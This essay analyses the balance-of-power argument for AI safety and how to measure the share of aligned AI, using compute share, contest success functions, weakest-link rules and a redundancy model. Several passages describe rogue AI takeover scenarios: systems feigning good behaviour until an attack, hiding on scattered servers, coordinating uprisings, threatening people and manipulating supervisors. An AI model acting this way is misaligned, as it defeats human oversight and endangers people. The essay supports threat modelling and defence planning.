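# Measuring AI capacity for a balance of power: compute share, capability share and control of critical positions

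## What does "the fraction of aligned AI" mean?

According to the balance-of-power argument, a world with powerful artificial intelligence could stay safe if it had many AI systems and enough of them were aligned to stop any rogue one from taking over. An aligned AI reliably acts as its legitimate human principals (the people or institutions it works for) intend, including when they ask it to defend against other AI. A rogue AI pursues aims its principals did not authorise and resists correction. Some systems are neither, such as an assistant that does its office work faithfully but balks at acting against another AI, and so adds nothing to a defence. If 90% of AI systems are aligned, the other 10% are therefore not necessarily rogue.

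People usually quantify "enough" aligned AI as a fraction, such as most AI or a large majority of it. But the argument's defenders have used fractions of several different quantities, mostly without noting the difference.

### How its defenders put it

Sam Altman gave an early version in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. He reasoned that most humans are good and that their collective force contains the bad ones. As quoted in Elektor Magazine, he thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors", and much less likely that a single AI would become a billion times more powerful than anything else. In this picture, a "society of AIs" polices itself, roughly as citizens police one another. If the picture implies a quantity at all, it is the number of good AIs compared with the number of bad ones.

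Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described something closer to a police force when TIME interviewed him in January 2024. He wanted developers to release AI as openly as possible, so that progress would be fast and people with bad intentions would always trail behind. After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." Asked about a person who deliberately builds a drive to dominate into an AI, he answered that smarter, good AIs would take it down, as police or armies would. The interviewer objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold in a world of openly shared AI. LeCun replied that American police have only a legal monopoly, and that many people there have access to extremely powerful weapons. He is right that a police force can work without owning every gun, but his reply leaves open how large an advantage the police need. He described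 that advantage as being "smarter", which refers to the quality of the good AIs rather than their number. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he was no more worried after leaving Meta to start his own company.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, bases his version of the balance-of-power argument on cybersecurity, where rival firms share their patches. SecurityInfoWatch's *What Cybersecurity Teaches Us About Surviving AI* quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that everybody has AIs and the developers stay close to one another, so an AI that does something surprising will not surprise the AI next to it. His argument depends on nobody getting far ahead.

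The fullest recent statement is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026 by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, one far beyond human ability, that person would win in court even when wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one. Similarly, a person with sole access to superintelligent hacking skill could break into almost anything, while giving everyone access would make every system more secure. In his view, safety against AI itself would then come from a great many agents, each aligned to its own user's goals, that check and compete with one another. Having several leading laboratories whose models have different values would strengthen the balance.

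Zuckerberg also says this could fail if an AI that improves itself learns to draw 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of electricity. Such a system could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a small fraction of the world's computing power. If the gain is exactly 100-fold and nobody else improves, the system would match the rest of the world with 1/101 of the computing power, or just under 1%. Zuckerberg therefore says people must direct the "significant majority of intelligence". He would tolerate some AI that sets its own goals, provided the rest outweighs it.

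So the defenders have asked for four different things: greater numbers, smarter systems, near-parity among developers and a majority of intelligence. A world could meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

Critics who take the argument seriously have mostly tried to identify its assumptions. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* grants LeCun's plan some promise but lists two conditions for its success. People would have to learn how to align a defensive AI reliably, which they cannot yet do. The defensive AI would also have to keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned one. That depends partly on whether the relevant technologies favour attack (infecting people may be much easier than curing them) and partly on how much performance the defensive AI gives up to be aligned. Even then, a group of defensive AIs that coordinated well enough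 to succeed might end up with uncontested power, which is the concentration Zuckerberg hopes to avoid.

### Karnofsky's reply

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky calls the balance-of-power idea a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI and other military technology. But he thinks a balance of power does not help if AI systems collectively have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. In that case, he writes, "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans" is what matters.

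The rest of his essay explains why that comparison worries him. He assumes AI with only roughly human skills. Whoever builds the first such system could run a huge number of copies, because running an AI takes far less computing power than creating it. In his scenario, businesses then use these systems throughout the economy, possibly to control robots and weapons. Apart from scattered incidents, the systems behave for a long time, much as a discontented population avoids doomed uprisings until it sees a real chance. People could shut down the few places that hold most of the servers, so the systems need a safe base. They might get one by recruiting human allies to rent property, or by faking normal work on a company's own machines. When the systems there move against humanity, AI systems elsewhere join in. People can switch off the ones they catch, but doing so means losing the use of their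 own servers and robots.

That last step damages the balance of power because the systems that people planned to rely on for defence stop working for them when an attack begins.

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. This supposition may be wrong, because AI systems with even slightly different goals might fail to cooperate, and each might gain more by exposing the others. But developers train their systems by very similar methods, which could give the systems similar faults. Systems with different aims might also reach a balance among themselves that leaves humans out.

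On this reading, Karnofsky and LeCun disagree mainly about which side AI systems would be on, and less about how a fight between them would go. Karnofsky's reply doesn't apply if nearly all AI is aligned, and if nearly all of it joins the attack, there is too little aligned AI left to act as LeCun's police. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much AI is aligned, so the argument needs a measure of that amount. The outcome also depends on how well the rogue systems coordinate, which the fraction doesn't measure, because ten rogue systems make up the same fraction whether they share one plan or follow ten separate ones.

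Karnofsky's scenario also makes the fraction hard to measure, because it implies that wide adoption cannot show whether AI is aligned. Zuckerberg reasons that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers must have solved alignment. But in Karnofsky's scenario, people adopt AI just as eagerly because it behaves well until it attacks. In practice, any published fraction of aligned AI will be the fraction that somebody believes to be aligned.

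### Models, copies and minds

Suppose the belief is right and the only task left is to count. That requires defining a few terms. A developer trains an AI model by having computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model to do work is called inference. Because the weights are a file, an operator can load them onto many machines and run many copies at once, each on a different job. People in the industry call a copy an agent when it uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps. Compute is computing power, for either training or inference, and the frontier is the set of strongest models at a given time.

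The number of AIs depends on whether one counts models or agents, and both counts are reasonable. At CSIS, a Washington think tank, Jensen Huang spoke of one and a half million AIs around the world, and from the context he seems to have meant models (CSIS, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*). In March 2026 he described a future in which 75,000 employees work with 7.5 million agents, or 100 agents per person (Fortune, 2026). The agents working with that one workforce would outnumber his worldwide count of AIs five to one.

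Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, by contrast counts fewer minds. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines a future with one to five AI companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. He calls the result "basically 10 minds". Copies of a model share its weights, so they also share whatever values training gave it. On this view, counting every copy badly overstates the number of minds.

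It also makes the fraction coarse. If one mind is rogue, all its copies are rogue, unless something alters individual copies after training. With ten equally numerous minds, the aligned share can therefore change only in steps of 10 percentage points.

A related mistake is to treat a probability as a fraction. Someone who puts alignment at 90% may mean that about nine in ten systems will be aligned. Or they may mean that the training method has a 90% chance of working, and that all the systems will be aligned if it works and none will if it doesn't. The expected share is 90% either way. But if ten systems succeed or fail independently, the chance that none is aligned is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they succeed or fail together, it is one in ten. The balance-of-power argument requires some aligned AI to defend against the rest, so it depends heavily on which meaning is intended. Copies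 of a single model are much closer to succeeding or failing together than independently.

### Three candidate measures

Both kinds of headcount treat all systems equally. Three measures could replace them, each weighting systems by a different property, and Zuckerberg's essay uses all three at different points.

Compute share is one side's share of the world's AI computing power. It measures hardware, usually in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, according to its peak specification. The aligned compute share would be the total H100e of the chips that run aligned AI, divided by the world total. Zuckerberg is referring to compute share when he writes that defenders will have more compute than attackers, and so will get much more intelligence out of the same models.

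Capability share is one side's part of total AI capability, on a stated scale. The scale must be stated because capability, unlike chips, has no natural unit, so a share only makes sense once somebody has chosen one. Capability share depends on what the systems can do, whatever they run on. Frontier-level capability means performance at or near that of the strongest existing models on the tasks that matter, which for a defence might be finding a flaw in software or tracing an intruder. LeCun's "smarter" refers to capability, as does Zuckerberg's remark that defenders will in some cases have more advanced models.

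Control of critical positions is harder to express as a fraction. A critical position is a system, permission or office through which many others can be reached, blocked or shut down. Examples are the key that certifies a software update for millions of machines and the authority to cut the power to a data centre. Positional control is the ability to decide what happens at such a position. Michael Thiessen illustrates this in a short LessWrong post with an AI that guards a house. It cannot just wait for an intruder, because another AI could cut off the electricity from elsewhere. To protect the house, it would have to monitor and control far more of the world than the house. Zuckerberg similarly proposes that laboratories help the government harden critical infrastructure and give it early versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can find and patch weaknesses before release.

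Two of these counts can give different results even in a small example. In a world with ten AI systems, nine aligned and one rogue, 90% of AI is aligned by headcount. But if each aligned system runs on 50 H100e of computing power and the rogue one runs on 550, the aligned systems have 450 of the 1,000 H100e, so only 45% of AI is aligned by computing power.

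## When does a share of resources give a share of control?

Running aligned AI on 90% of the world's chips is reassuring only if that share of chips gives roughly the same share of control over what happens. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the best-known reason to think it might. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was asking who ends up deciding how the universe's resources are used in the very long run. His reasoning also applies to nearer contests, as long as both sides need roughly the same things to win.

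Suppose rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control the other 99%. A group of humans with 1% of the resources could carry out an equivalent of any plan the rogue AI has for gaining influence. The humans can form 99 such groups. By symmetry, each group should expect to do as well as the rogue AI, so the humans together should expect 99% of the influence.

This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a rogue AI may know exactly. The word "stealing" is a little misleading,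 because the assumption is only that an equally good plan exists, not that humans must watch the AI and copy it.

Christiano finds this most plausible for gathering resources, since an aligned AI can earn money in all the ways an unaligned one can and pay it into a different account. Other strategies are easier for a large group to copy than for a small one, so a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but a minority often can't copy a majority's. For example, working mainly with partners who share one's values works better the more common those values are.

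If all this is right, measuring the aligned side's share of resources is enough to tell whether it will keep control. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, expresses doubt that the outcome would "just be a numbers game".

### Taylor's theorem

Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, n players each choose an action, and their actions determine how one unit of a prize is divided among them, with nobody getting less than zero. The division can also depend on an unknown fact about the world, X. The game is symmetric if a player's share depends on what everybody does, not on who the player is. A coalition is a set of players who plan together, and its policy is a probability distribution over its members' actions.

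Taylor proved that, for any given policy of the other side, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players has a policy that wins at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the value of X. Here k can be any whole number above 1, and setting k = 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

The proof treats everyone outside the large coalition as a single opponent with at most 1/k of the players. The large coalition splits into k − 1 teams, each as big as the opponent, and any players left over can do what they like. Each team independently draws its actions from the same distribution the opponent uses. The k − 1 teams and the opponent are then interchangeable, so they all expect the same amount. Their total can't exceed one, so the opponent expects at most 1/k and the large coalition gets the rest. The teams never have to coordinate, which helps if a small side can spy on a large one more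 easily than the reverse.

A minority has no comparable guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which everyone picks a number from 1 to k and the prize goes to those who picked what most players picked. A majority coalition chooses a number at random and all its members play it. An outsider has only a 1/k chance of guessing that number, so when k is large, even 49% of the players may win almost nothing.

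Even for a majority, the guarantee rises in steps. It stays at half the prize for every coalition between 50% and two-thirds of the players, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no higher guarantee holds in every game. In one game, for example, five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize. Two players form an alliance, and one picks red while the other picks blue. If the other three all pick blue, the alliance's red player takes the whole prize. If the three split two and one, the less popular colour has one player from each side, and each side gets half. So the three can't get more than half the prize, even though they are three-fifths of the players.

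The theorem assumes a fixed prize, symmetry, and knowledge of the opponent's policy. In the real world, the right way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, so an "action" in the theorem has to mean something like a general recipe for turning those circumstances into resources. Taylor herself did not find it obvious how to infer such a recipe from another agent's behaviour. The difficulty is worse when one side is defending. Engineers trying to close every flaw in a company's network don't protect it by copying an intruder who is looking for a single flaw. They could break into the intruder's machines instead, but only if they knew where those machines were.

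### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. Some are relevant to stopping a rogue AI, but others, such as the drift of human values over generations, have little to do with it.

He starts with alignment. If people can build smart AI but can't align it, building a very smart AI helps only those whose goals happen to match the AI's. Humans might then own 99% of the world's chips but be unable to use them for their own ends.

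Threats could also give a group more control than its share of resources. Christiano imagined a world where 99% of agents share one set of values, and the 1% with different values threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy, because carrying out the threat would destroy what it wants to keep. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes a fixed prize, and here everyone could end up with nothing. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal. He worried less about reckless agents, because he thought someone trying to kill everyone was much more likely to succeed than someone was to do it by accident.

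Humans are also physically fragile. A rogue AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and an aligned AI meanwhile has to keep its people alive. Machines are somewhat fragile too, because they need power stations and chip factories. People can also be persuaded, so if an aligned AI does whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can target that person instead of the AI. People could protect themselves by cutting off most contact with others, but few would be willing to.

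Groups may also differ in how well they coordinate. Several rogue AI systems with explicit goals might easily write down a compromise and act as one, while the humans' 99 groups argue among themselves. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems everywhere join an uprising once it starts, has the same structure. Christiano is not very worried about this, because people who want flexible influence can divide the proceeds of a joint effort equally, or even hold a lottery for them.

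The last failure on his list, that people care about many things besides the long-run future, bears most directly on measurement. If the rogue AI devotes all of its 1% of resources to gaining influence and humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the rogue AI's expected share rises from 1% to about 9% (1 part in 10.9). One can correct for this by counting only what each side would commit to gaining influence, which may be far less than what it owns.

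Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, with its failures treated as separate risks. He adds that a large human coalition isn't limited to copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. LeCun's idea of police is closer to this than to copying. But the majority has to find out what the minority is doing early enough to stop it.

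### A side that can eliminate its opponent

So far, this section has treated influence as something each side builds up. But if one side can destroy the other in a single blow, its starting share may not matter. A rogue AI that starts with a 1% share and wipes out everyone else ends with 100%, and its victims cannot respond by copying the strike.

The power to eliminate other groups is a serious objection to the symmetry argument, but only because the groups are not equally ready to strike. Suppose that 99 aligned groups and one rogue AI were all able to strike first and equally ready to do it, and that the aligned groups wouldn't strike one another. Each group would have the same chance of being first, so an aligned group would win 99 times out of 100. But the rogue AI knows whom it would attack, while the aligned groups may not know that it exists, because a small side surrounded by larger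 ones has a strong reason to hide. Even if they suspected something, most people would refuse to launch a strike that killed bystanders. So the aligned groups wait, and the rogue AI chooses whether and when to attack. The outcome then depends mostly on whether the attack works, and so on weapons and defences rather than shares.

The usual reply, associated with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, is that attackers start with far fewer resources than defenders. Ngo was discussing AI that escapes and copies itself from machine to machine. He argued that it would live on the fringes of society, constantly evading people's attempts to find it and shut it down, and would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories despite having far less computing power. If it grew big enough to spend large sums, it would also have to fool the police. Ngo limited this argument to AI of roughly human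 ability or slightly more, and thought superintelligent systems could overcome all these obstacles.

His reply works well against a rogue AI that needs to grow before it can strike, but not if 1% is already enough. The rogue AI must also grow faster than everyone else to increase its share. Starting from 1 against 99, it must double about 6.6 more times than the rest of the world to draw level. It is hard to judge whether it could do that unseen. Chips and power stations are difficult to hide, but a rogue AI might pursue a ruthless military build-up that human governments would hesitate to match. Ngo himself worried more about misaligned models that people deploy on purpose for sensitive work. Those models wouldn't need to hide or find their own computers, and an optimistic count would include them in the 99%.

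*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a participant's account of a scenario exercise in Washington. An AI went openly rogue, and the players responded by unplugging servers internationally. It took them a few months to lock everything down. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players lost. The result reflects what the participants believed a hidden superintelligence could do, so it is weak evidence of what one could actually do. But unplugging the servers also switched off all the AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one, which cut the aligned share to nothing when the players needed it.

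### Values that compete better

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued in a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* that two sides with equal resources and equally capable, perfectly obedient AI might still not be evenly matched. He distinguishes two disadvantages a side can have. The first is the extra effort of getting an AI to pursue the goal its owners chose, which better alignment techniques could remove. The second comes from the content of the goal, because a side that won't lie, cares about suffering and stops to reflect on whether it is making a mistake has fewer plans open to it than a side without those constraints.

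Under the strategy-stealing assumption, a utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips would behave identically until the end, when each uses the resources it has gained differently. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent with these values might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while an agent with any other use for the galaxy, even making paperclips, would not.

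Negotiation doesn't solve this problem as it can an arms race, because the locusts don't regard the burning as a loss. Two ordinary rivals both lose by building huge arsenals, so each gains from an agreement to stop. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require somebody to prevent or restrain values like the locusts', and he finds the amount of central control this implies frightening.

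People disagree about how large the disadvantage would be. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that conflict in space favours the defender at around 80%, which would mean that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith seems amazed that anyone is confident about warfare between galaxies, and I doubt anyone should be. A similar disadvantage on Earth doesn't depend on the physics of space conflict. An aligned AI that must obey the law, wait for human approval and spare bystanders will get less out of the same computers than a rogue AI that ignores all three.

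He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. The result can also depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. In such cases, no single number can represent a side's strength, because its odds depend on its opponent and on where they fight.

### Contest success functions

Christiano's argument makes expected influence proportional to resources. Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and war treat that as one case among many. They use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock, who was studying how firms compete for political favours. If the aligned side commits s units of resources and the rogue side commits r, the aligned side's success is

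p = s^m / (s^m + r^m)

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) calls m the "mass effect parameter", which sets how strongly an advantage in resources raises p. With a split of 90 to 10, the aligned side's p is 75% if m = 0.5, 90% if m = 1 and 98.8% if m = 2. Christiano's proportional result corresponds to m = 1. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches Lanchester's equations of military combat, in which the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

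That adjustment can matter more than m. With the 100-fold efficiency gain that Zuckerberg worries about, a rogue side with 1% of the resources would have nearly even odds, whether m is 0.5, 1 or 2.

As Hirshleifer notes, p can be either the probability of winning the whole prize or the proportion of the prize won. Keeping 90% of the world for certain is very different from having a 90% chance of keeping all of it. The difference grows if the contest repeats, because a defender with a 90% chance of surviving each of ten independent attacks has only a 35% chance of surviving them all. If the chance of surviving each attack is 98.8%, the chance of surviving all ten is 88%.

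In Tullock's formula only the ratio of s to r matters, so once m is known, the share settles the odds. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference matters instead:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − r)))

Here k does the job that m did, and its size depends on the units in which one counts resources. With k = 0.05, the two formulas give these chances for the aligned side:

| Aligned against rogue | Aligned share | Ratio, m = 0.5 | Ratio, m = 1 | Ratio, m = 2 | Difference, k = 0.05 |
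|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 against 10 | 90% | 75% | 90% | 98.8% | 98% |
| 9 against 1 | 90% | 75% | 90% | 98.8% | 60% |
| 580 against 500 | 54% | 52% | 54% | 57% | 98% |

In the difference form, the first two rows have very different odds despite having the same share, and the third row has the same odds as the first with a very different share. If the difference form is right and 90% of AI is aligned, aligned AI could be nearly certain to win or have not much better than even odds, depending on how much AI there is.

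The formulas can be understood as making different assumptions about luck. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, distinguish between multiplicative and additive noise. Multiplicative noise changes a side's strength by a percentage, so it matters as much between large forces as between small ones. Additive noise changes it by an absolute amount, which can decide a skirmish but has little effect in a large battle. They think additive noise may be equally plausible, depending on the application. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya reviewed the theory and found four kinds of derivation that lead to a family of functions including Tullock's. His formula is therefore a reasonable default, but a fight between AI systems may not meet the assumptions of any of the four.

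As a rough guide, Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons stay fully effective, and the difference form to fit where there are refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A rogue AI hiding on scattered machines looks much more like the second case. In the difference form, even a side that commits nothing keeps some chance of success, because the other side still has to find it.

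Both formulas take effort as their input, and a side's effort depends on how much it wants to win. In one of Hirshleifer's examples with the difference form, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, k is 0.04, and a unit of effort is equally effective for both. Each side chooses the effort that gives it the largest net gain, given what the other does. The side that values the prize more commits about 66 units, while the other commits none and gets a 6.7% share.

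## Does defence depend on the total, the strongest or the weakest?

Contest success functions take one number for each side's effort. But the aligned side would consist of many AI systems with different owners and abilities, so its strength depends on the aggregation rule, which describes how their separate efforts combine. Under some rules a thousand mediocre defenders could stop a strong attacker, and under others they would do no better than one of them alone.

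This distinction comes from the economics of public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit a whole community, including people who did nothing to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that people's contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

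Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city under attack. The defence depends on total effort if one wall protects the city and its strength comes from the builders' combined work. It depends on the weakest link if the wall's height varies and its lowest point decides the outcome. It depends on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters. If three builders contribute efforts of 9, 3 and 1, the total is 13, the best shot is 9 and the weakest link is 1. Adding a fourth builder with an effort of 0.5 raises the total to 13.5, leaves the best shot at 9 and lowers the weakest link to 0.5.

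Under total effort, compute share is a sensible measure, because whoever has more chips can run more copies of a model and every copy adds something. Under best shot, extra copies of a weaker model add nothing, and defence depends on which side has frontier-level capability. Under weakest link, defence depends on whether defenders cover every critical position and how well they hold the worst one. Hirshleifer expected the weakest-link rule where any one contributor's failure spoils the whole result, as when one link of a chain breaks, and the best-shot rule where there is a single overwhelmingly important prize that anybody's effort might win.

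*Identifying Tipping Points in a Decision-Theoretic Model of Network Security* (2012) describes later work that defines total effort as the average protection of the systems in a network. An average behaves like a fraction, so protecting 9 systems out of 10 gives the same average as protecting 900 out of 1,000, even though the sum is 100 times larger in the second case. Someone who says that 90% of AI must be aligned is implicitly using the average.

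In a recent argument about hacking, defence depends on total effort. The UK's AI Security Institute let AI models attack a test network with up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. An attempt by Mythos, a model from Anthropic, cost about $12,500, and models given that budget were still making progress when it ran out. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) concludes that defenders must spend more tokens finding the flaws in a system than attackers will spend exploiting them, and that "you don't get points for being clever." If that is right, defenders can buy security with computing power. But the test shows only that more tokens helped within the range tested. Returns could fall at larger budgets, and a weaker model might never find a flaw that a stronger one finds quickly.

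The same choice of rule arises in judging how aligned a whole population of AI systems is. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) remark that the relevant measure may be the average, maximum or minimum alignment, depending on the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how). If one misaligned frontier system is enough for a catastrophe, the minimum matters, and it is alarming when many developers gain frontier-level capability. If aligned systems pool their defences, the average matters, and having many developers may protect people. They give no example for the maximum, but it would fit a world where one very capable, well-aligned system could police all the others. They make the remark in passing and do not test it, but it explains how an optimist and a pessimist could agree about how aligned every system is and still disagree about the danger.

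However, minimum alignment describes the worst potential attacker, whereas a weakest link is the worst-defended position. A badly misaligned system can do little harm if every position withstands attack.

### Defenders who leave the work to others

The rules also affect how much effort defenders choose to make. Varian assumed that each defender weighs its own benefit from a working system against its own costs. When defence depends on total effort, the defender with the highest benefit relative to cost makes all the effort, and the others rely on it. If the defenders are identical, adding more of them doesn't increase the total effort, even though the amount best for the group keeps rising.

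If defenders' costs differ, a larger group tends to be safer when defence depends on total effort, because it is more likely to include somebody who can defend cheaply. It tends to be less safe when defence depends on the weakest link, because it is also more likely to include somebody who finds defence expensive and does little of it.

Hirshleifer found that communities fall short of the ideal amount by less under weakest link, and by more under best shot, than in the ordinary case where contributions add up. Under weakest link, nobody can make up for a person who shirks, so shirkers harm themselves too. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory with people who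 chose their contributions one after another, and found strong support for it.

This is a problem for a defence that depends on frontier-level capability. Suppose five companies each have a model that could track down a rogue AI, and one success would be enough. Each company has a reason to keep its best model on paying work and let another company handle the search. Governments could change that by paying for the work or punishing neglect. Varian showed that when defence depends on total effort, fining the defender with the lowest costs can raise effort to the ideal level, if the fine for a failure equals the harm to everyone else. Without such an arrangement, a measure of the capability defenders own will overstate how much of it they use for defence.

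### The redundancy model

*"Redundant" AI alignment*, a blog post, applies these rules to AI systems that police one another. Its author assumes that people have largely worked out how to align a superhuman AI with a given person, and asks whether it would help to run many such systems, each working for a different person. In the model, each of n systems has a capability drawn independently from the same distribution. A system with capability x tries to escape human control with probability p(x). If it does, the others shut it down provided that their combined capacity, C, is greater than x. Otherwise, a catastrophe happens. Whether the others can stop an escape therefore depends on how C combines their capabilities.

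In the post's first case, only the strongest defender counts, so C is the maximum of the others' capabilities. A rogue system with a capability of 10 beats three defenders with 4 each, because 10 is more than 4. Only the most capable system can escape under this rule, so the probability of catastrophe is the probability that it goes rogue. If every system has the same probability p of going rogue, say 5%, the probability of catastrophe is 5% whether there are two systems or two thousand. If p rises with capability, extra systems make catastrophe more likely, because the strongest of many systems tends to be more capable than the strongest of a few.

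If the defenders' capabilities add up perfectly, the same three defenders have a combined capability of 12 and stop the rogue. Extra systems also help a great deal. If each system's capability is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the chance that the strongest of n systems is more capable than all the others combined is 1/(n − 1)!. That is one in two for three systems, one in 24 for five and one in 362,880 for ten. A catastrophe also requires the strongest system to go rogue.

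Real defenders would probably lose something by working together, so the author adds a collaboration cost, c. When M defenders work together, their combined capacity is

C = M^(−c) × (the sum of their capabilities)

and they choose the team that makes C as large as possible. If c is 0, they cooperate perfectly. If c is 1 or more, teamwork never helps and only the strongest defender counts. In between, the rule is a compromise between total effort and best shot. The three defenders in the example have a capacity of 12 × 3^(−c), which is more than 10 only if c is below about 0.166. Losing a sixth of their combined strength is enough to defeat them.

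Finally, the author multiplies C by an asymmetry factor, a, because catching a rogue system may be harder or easier than escaping. The author thinks a is probably below 1, since a rogue system can hide its intentions until the best moment to escape. With a = 0.8, the three defenders have a capacity of at most 9.6 and lose even if they cooperate perfectly. When a is below 1, systems other than the most capable one may also be able to escape. The factor also addresses Fogelson and colleagues' point that attack and defence may need different scales. Skill at finding flaws in software is different from skill at repairing them.

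The formula also gives the number of defenders with a capability of 4 that it takes to stop the rogue system with 10:

| Collaboration cost c | Asymmetry a | Defenders needed | Their share of total capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 55% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 46 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9,537 | 99.97% |

So the share of capability that defenders need can be anything from a bare majority to nearly everything, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured and on how the defenders' capability is divided. With c = 0.5 and a = 0.37, one defender with a capability of 28 could replace the 46 weaker ones while holding only 74% of the total.

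The author expresses uncertainty about these numbers with probability distributions, or priors. The prior for p is a Beta(1,19) distribution, which has an average of 5%. For c, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The logarithm of a follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so a has a median of 0.37 and a 16% chance of favouring the defenders. The author calls p "very much up for debate" and invites readers who disagree with the priors to use their own.

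The distribution of capabilities depends on how AI systems improve. If improvements come at random times and each adds a fixed amount, the systems stay fairly close together. The author thought it more likely that each improvement multiplies a system's capability. Capabilities then follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few systems are far ahead of the rest, and the gaps widen over time.

The author simulated an early stage and a later one. In the early stage, the logarithm of capability has a mean and variance of 1, so a system one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as capable as the median system. The post reports with 95% confidence that the probability of catastrophe at this stage is 15% or less for ten systems, and that it is very probably 1% or less for 200. In the later stage, the mean and variance are both 10, and a system one standard deviation above the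 median is about 24 times as capable as the median system. A probability of catastrophe above 10% is then still quite likely, even with 200 systems.

The early figures are less reassuring than they look. Under the author's prior, the 95% upper bound on p is 14.6%, so in the bad cases ten systems that watch one another are about as dangerous as a single system that nobody watches. Each added system can guard against the others, but it may also go rogue. If p is 5%, the chance that at least one of ten goes rogue is 40%.

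The figure for 200 systems is also hard to reconcile with the priors. With c = 0.5 and a = 0.37, the middle of their ranges, the strongest of 200 systems in the early stage would typically have a capability of about 40, while the best team the others could form would have a capacity of only about 27. The strongest system would usually escape if it tried, so with p at 5% the probability of catastrophe would be at least 4%, not 1%. The finding that protection weakens as capabilities spread out is more reliable, because it follows from the formula and doesn't depend on a particular choice of priors.

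The author concluded that redundancy is worth having while superhuman AI is in its early stages, but may become less effective quite quickly. A reader commenting on *Redundant AI alignment*, the LessWrong version of the post, suggested that more capable systems might be more likely to go rogue because they have more actions to choose from, including ways to manipulate their human supervisors, and are better at finding them. The author replied that it may be best to assume that p rises with capability, to see how bad things could get.

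The model also favours the defenders by counting every other system towards a rogue system's capture, including any that have gone rogue themselves. The formula for C therefore omits the aligned fraction, which is the quantity that matters to the balance-of-power argument. The author admits that rogue systems might hide their plans and help one another, and that capabilities might not be independent. Counting only aligned defenders would barely change C if rogue systems were few and weak, but could change it drastically if they included the strongest.

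### When every position must hold

Suppose defenders have to protect 100 critical positions and have a 99% chance of holding each one. If the positions fail independently, the chance that they all hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of holding them all, the defenders would have to cut the failure rate at each position from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

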